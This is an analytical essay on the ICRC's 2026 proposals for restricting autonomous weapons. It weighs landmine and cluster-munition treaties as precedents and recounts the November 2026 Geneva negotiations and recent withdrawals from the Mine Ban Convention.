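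| Subject | May 2021 | August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unpredictable weapons | Ban those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain | Keep the draft's ban on use where people cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires |
| Targets | Limit them, "such as" to military objectives by nature | Add a rule that use "is restricted to military objectives by nature" |
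| Time, area and scale | Limit all three | No separate wording; keep the draft's specific measures for human judgement and control |
| Surroundings | Limit them, "such as" to places without civilians | No separate wording |

The change on unpredictable weapons is partly a rearrangement. The 2021 ban covered weapons whose effects people cannot explain. The 2026 draft makes explainability a separate requirement for how the weapon functions, alongside predictability, reliability and traceability.

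A restriction on targets that was once an example has become a rule the ICRC wants in the experts' text. Earlier versions of the text limited autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, but the draft dropped this, and the ICRC asked for it to be restored. The ICRC also repeated its call for a ban, missing from the draft, on autonomous weapons that target people. The restriction to objectives by nature would most constrain armies whose opponents fight from civilian pickups, because a person would have to choose each of those targets.

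Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature would change little for BONUS, Harpy or CAPTOR, which already attack such objects. The main legal worry about a CAPTOR is how long it stays active, and the ICRC's August additions contain no time limit.

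## What the landmine ban suggests

As early as 1907, states agreed rules for sea mines that put a time limit on a weapon that waits for its target. The ICRC treats those rules and the later landmine treaties as precedents for regulating autonomous weapons. Landmines also provide evidence, missing from the rest of its argument, of what happened when armed forces did not keep an autonomous weapon under the tight constraints they apply to ship-defence guns.

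### Why a mine counts as autonomous

After a soldier lays and arms a landmine, a sensor, which may be just a pressure plate or a tripwire, detonates it when anything pushes or pulls hard enough. The soldier does not choose who sets it off, or when. For this reason, the ICRC's December 2025 paper calls such mines and booby traps, whose target profile is a weight or a touch, "rudimentary autonomous weapons".

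A command-detonated mine may contain the same explosive, but somebody watches the road and presses a switch when a particular target arrives. That person chooses the target and when to detonate the mine, so the mine is not autonomous.

Landmines show that a simple rule doesn't make a weapon's outcomes predictable. People who separate "automated" from "autonomous" weapons would call a landmine automated, since few weapons follow a simpler rule. An engineer can say exactly how its pressure plate will behave, but the soldier who buried it doesn't know whether another soldier or a child will step on it.

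Landmines came into the argument late. Davison and Giacca's 2016 background paper covered sea mines that launch torpedoes but not landmines, although the ICRC's definition did not exclude them. In 2020 Boulanin, Davison and colleagues mentioned landmines as a weapon that nobody can supervise. Davison did not bring them up in the SafeGround interview a year later, though his description of using an autonomous weapon, "you activate a weapon and it triggers itself", also fits a landmine. By October 2025 the ICRC listed mines first among existing autonomous weapons. It also made them the exception, because armed forces had used them "in a much less restrictive manner", with unacceptable consequences.

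### From rules of use to a ban

| Year | Agreement | Main requirements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1907 | Hague Convention VIII, on sea mines that explode on contact | Floating mines must become harmless within an hour of their users losing control of them, and moored mines as soon as they break loose. No mining of enemy coasts and ports solely to stop merchant ships |
| 1980 | Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | No indiscriminate use of landmines, limits on their use in populated areas, and records of planned minefields |
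| 1995 | Protocol IV to the same convention | No laser weapons made specifically to blind people permanently |
| 1996 | Amended Protocol II | Armies must fence, mark and monitor fields of anti-personnel mines, or else use mines that soon destroy and deactivate themselves |
| 1997 | Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention | No use, production, stockpiling or transfer of mines that a person sets off |
| 2008 | Convention on Cluster Munitions | No cluster munitions, except for narrow types such as those with fewer than ten submunitions that each find and attack a single target object |

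A treaty that describes a mechanism can quickly become outdated, as the 1907 rules show. They cover mines that explode on contact, so they don't cover the CAPTOR mine, which detects submarines by sound. The ICRC's definition is based on what the user decides, so it should last longer.

A technical annex to the 1996 protocol limits how long anti-personnel mines outside a fenced field may stay active. No more than 10% may fail to self-destruct within 30 days of laying, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. The annex shows that states can agree on numerical limits, which the ICRC's proposals for other autonomous weapons still lack.

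The same protocol supports the ICRC's view that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins at activation. The ICRC points out that several of the protocol's rules that usually govern attacks apply from the moment someone lays a mine. That is reasonable support, although states wrote those rules for one type of weapon and did not settle the question for autonomous weapons in general.

### Limits on design, time and place

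One of the three lessons the ICRC draws from these treaties is that states can restrict how a weapon is designed, where it is used and for how long. The ICRC calls the existing rules "indicative baselines" for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

States tried limits on time and place for anti-personnel mines, found those limits inadequate and banned the mines instead. Why, then, would similar limits be enough for other autonomous weapons?

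States signed the landmine ban before the stricter limits in the 1996 protocol had a proper trial. They adopted the protocol in May 1996 and signed the ban in December 1997, a year before the protocol came into force. The 1980 rules, which relied heavily on soldiers to take care and keep records, had failed. According to the ICRC, an overwhelming majority of states then judged that even the tighter rules would not be enough. They may well have been right, but they were predicting what armies would do without having seen the 1996 limits at work.

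Most other autonomous weapons differ from anti-personnel mines in important ways. They attack objects that are military by nature, while an anti-personnel mine explodes under whoever steps on it. Crews also supervise many of these weapons. And the ban covers only anti-personnel mines, so anti-vehicle mines remain lawful under restrictions.

The distinction between autonomous weapons and landmines is convincing for a ship's gun, which has a narrow range of targets, a crew and an off switch. It is weaker for a Harpy, and weaker still for a CAPTOR, which may stay active for months. Nothing would distinguish a long-lived, unsupervised weapon with a broad target profile from a landmine, however advanced its software. The mine treaties therefore support the ICRC's insistence on combining several limits, and give little reason to trust a time limit or a fence alone.

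Anti-vehicle mines are the weakest part of the answer. A simple pressure fuse set for a heavy vehicle can be triggered by a loaded bus as well as a tank. If the ICRC's proposed limits applied to these mines, many would break the rule that restricts targets to military objectives by nature. States accepted this risk when they kept the mines legal, perhaps because armies valued them, so the mines' legality is not evidence that the restrictions protect civilians well.

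The Convention on Cluster Munitions is a closer precedent than the landmine ban, although the ICRC gives it less space. It exempts one type of munition, in which each submunition must detect and engage a single object and be able to destroy and deactivate itself electronically. BONUS, which carries two submunitions, is of this type. States therefore wrote conditions for an autonomous weapon into a binding treaty, and these resemble what the ICRC now wants: a cap on the number of engagements, objects as targets and a limited active life. Opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons can also use the example, because the exemption favours weapons with better sensors.

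### Stricter protection for people

The ICRC's second lesson is that the law often protects people more strictly than objects. States banned anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines, and blinding lasers but not lasers that damage equipment. The ICRC notes that these bans did not stop armies from developing similar technologies for use against objects. This suggests that a ban on autonomous weapons that target people need not stop navies from using autonomous missile defences.

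On this basis the ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly". Its legal argument is that a person's status can change within seconds and often depends on intentions that no sensor can detect. A soldier who lowers a rifle to surrender may look much like one who is about to raise it. States also disagree about what a white flag means. Belgium and France read it as surrender, while Canada and the United States read it as a wish to negotiate. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them stays protected from attack, but one who steals them to help the enemy temporarily loses that protection.

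The ICRC adds that swarms of anti-personnel weapons unable to recognise surrender or injury might leave no survivors. This could break the rule against denying quarter (fighting on the basis that nobody will be spared).

In the SafeGround interview, Davison argued on ethical grounds that a decision to kill needs effective human deliberation. Without it, he said, nobody has made a morally responsible decision or recognised the dignity of the person who dies. He suggested that states could set limits by distinguishing weapons that target people from those that target objects. This is close to the ICRC's proposal, although he did not call for a ban in that passage.

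The legal argument is strong because it does not depend on the technology being poor. A camera that could recognise every rifle would still not show why somebody was carrying one. The ethical argument applies to more weapons than the proposed ban covers. An autonomous munition that destroys a tank also kills the crew, without anyone having deliberated about their deaths. Davison accepted that the concern extends to any autonomous weapon that endangers life, but called it most acute for weapons that target people. A ban only on weapons that target people directly is a compromise between that principle and what armies might accept.

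The ICRC is also inconsistent about which autonomous weapons already exist. It says that present practice supports its proposed ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, because armed forces use autonomous weapons against objects, and that the ban would work best before anyone develops anti-personnel versions. But anti-personnel mines are autonomous weapons by the ICRC's own definition, and armies have used them for generations. The ICRC presumably means newer weapons that search for people. Unless a treaty limited the ban to those weapons, it would also cover anti-personnel mines, including those of states that never gave them up.

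### Acting before armies field a weapon

Third, the ICRC argues that the most successful agreements banned weapons before armies used them in battle. Its examples are the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states renounced certain exploding bullets, and the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. It says full compliance was possible because nobody had fielded the weapons. By contrast, military powers have been reluctant to give up anti-personnel mines before potential adversaries do.

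Two examples are not many, and there is a selection effect because states find it easiest to renounce weapons they do not much want. Early action may have helped with blinding lasers, but so may their limited military value, and the ICRC does not try to separate the two explanations. Autonomous weapons clearly appeal to armies, which makes them more like mines than blinding lasers.

The lesson also does not fit well with an argument based on weapons already in service, such as the Phalanx and the Harpy, because it is too late to act before anyone fields them. The lesson can apply only to weapons that armies have not yet adopted, such as those that hunt for people, and there it gives states a good reason to act quickly.

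### Where mines are a poor comparison

Much of the harm from landmines comes from their persistence. Nobody can recall them, and they go on killing after the war, whereas a loitering munition runs out of fuel within hours. The record of mines is therefore good evidence that removing limits on time and supervision is dangerous, and it fills part of the gap in premise 4. It is much weaker evidence about weapons that move, adapt or operate in swarms.

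Campaigners for the mine ban could also point to people whom mines had already killed and maimed. Davison acknowledged in the SafeGround interview that there is usually less information from the field about new weapons, so the ICRC has to assess their "foreseeable impact". He also warned that claims about new weapons often rest on unrealistic scenarios. He seems to have had exaggerated capabilities in mind, but the warning applies equally to predictions of harm. The ICRC answers that people would be harmed while governments waited for proof. This is a fair reason to act on weaker evidence, but acting on weaker evidence makes a detailed account of the expected harm more important.

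A better sensor might identify who is standing on a mine, which a pressure plate cannot do. That improvement matters for weapons that target objects, as the exemption for some sensor-fuzed weapons shows, but it matters much less for weapons that target people.

Davison said autonomy is "a feature" that armies could add to any weapon, not a specific category of weapon. This is another difference from landmines, and it may be the one that matters most for drafting a ban. A government can count its landmines, destroy them and invite others to watch, but it can't do the same with a mode in a fire-control program, which somebody could reinstall in an afternoon. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would therefore be harder to verify than the mine ban, even if every state joined.

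### The case against a treaty

Russia argues that existing humanitarian law governs autonomous weapons, as JURIST reports from the November 2026 conference in Geneva. It also says the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States prefers non-binding norms to treaty prohibitions.

The American case rests partly on the benefits of autonomy. In 2018 the United States gave the government experts a working paper, *Humanitarian Benefits of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Its examples included munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves, so the United States had also learned from unexploded weapons that more automation can make weapons safer. The ICRC agrees about that feature and wants to require it where nobody can supervise the weapon. The two disagree about whether such improvements should remain voluntary.

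Russia's point about existing law deserves some credit, since the ICRC itself writes that rigorous legal reviews of new weapons should already lead states to many of the limits it proposes. But the ICRC adds that states disagree about what the existing rules require, and that a treaty would settle this. The history of mines supports the ICRC's view. The general duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians already applied to mines, but states still found that they needed specific rules, then stricter ones. A treaty would change little for governments that read the law as the ICRC does. It would mainly restrict those that read it more loosely, which helps to explain why they resist one.

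The argument about defence interests is harder to answer, because some members of the Mine Ban Convention have recently acted on it.

### How the precedent stands in late 2026

Mines and unexploded munitions killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). The figure comes from *Landmine Monitor 2026*, the yearly report of the campaign that pressed for the ban. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reports at least 1,955 deaths and 4,930 injuries. The New Indian Express' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that children are 36% of the civilian casualties of known age since 1999.

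The total is a poor measure of whether the ban works. It includes unexploded munitions that the ban does not cover, and wars in Myanmar and Syria, which had not joined the treaty, drove the increase. The ICRC says the number of mine victims has fallen greatly since 1997. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) puts clearance in 2025 at 163 square kilometres of land and 115,000 anti-personnel mines.

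The withdrawals weaken the precedent more. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined. Ukraine cannot complete a withdrawal while it is at war, so in July 2025 it told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty, a step the treaty does not provide for.

These five governments had accepted the ban for years and left when they came to fear an invasion by Russia, which had not joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons would come under the same pressure if Russia stayed out. The five might also resist the ICRC's proposed ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons unless it made an exception for mines.

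Supporters of a treaty had a large majority before the Geneva conference. Løvold, who writes in favour of binding rules, reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons in late October. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* lists 98 states in favour, although JURIST describes the same 98 as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

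But the convention works by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was cut back during the last night. At around 2 a.m. on 21 November, under the text, the experts would still "negotiate" an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 a.m. both had been removed.

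The expert group will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The new mandate goes only slightly further than the group's 2023 mandate, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The experts have moved from listing the parts of a text to writing one, but its legal force is still undecided and every state still holds a veto.

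Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. Landmine campaigners did this after they were disappointed by the 1996 protocol. Canada launched a separate process that October, and it produced the ban in 14 months. China, Russia and the United States stayed out. Their absence would be a bigger problem this time, because all three develop autonomous weapons and the proposed limits would matter most for armies that have them.
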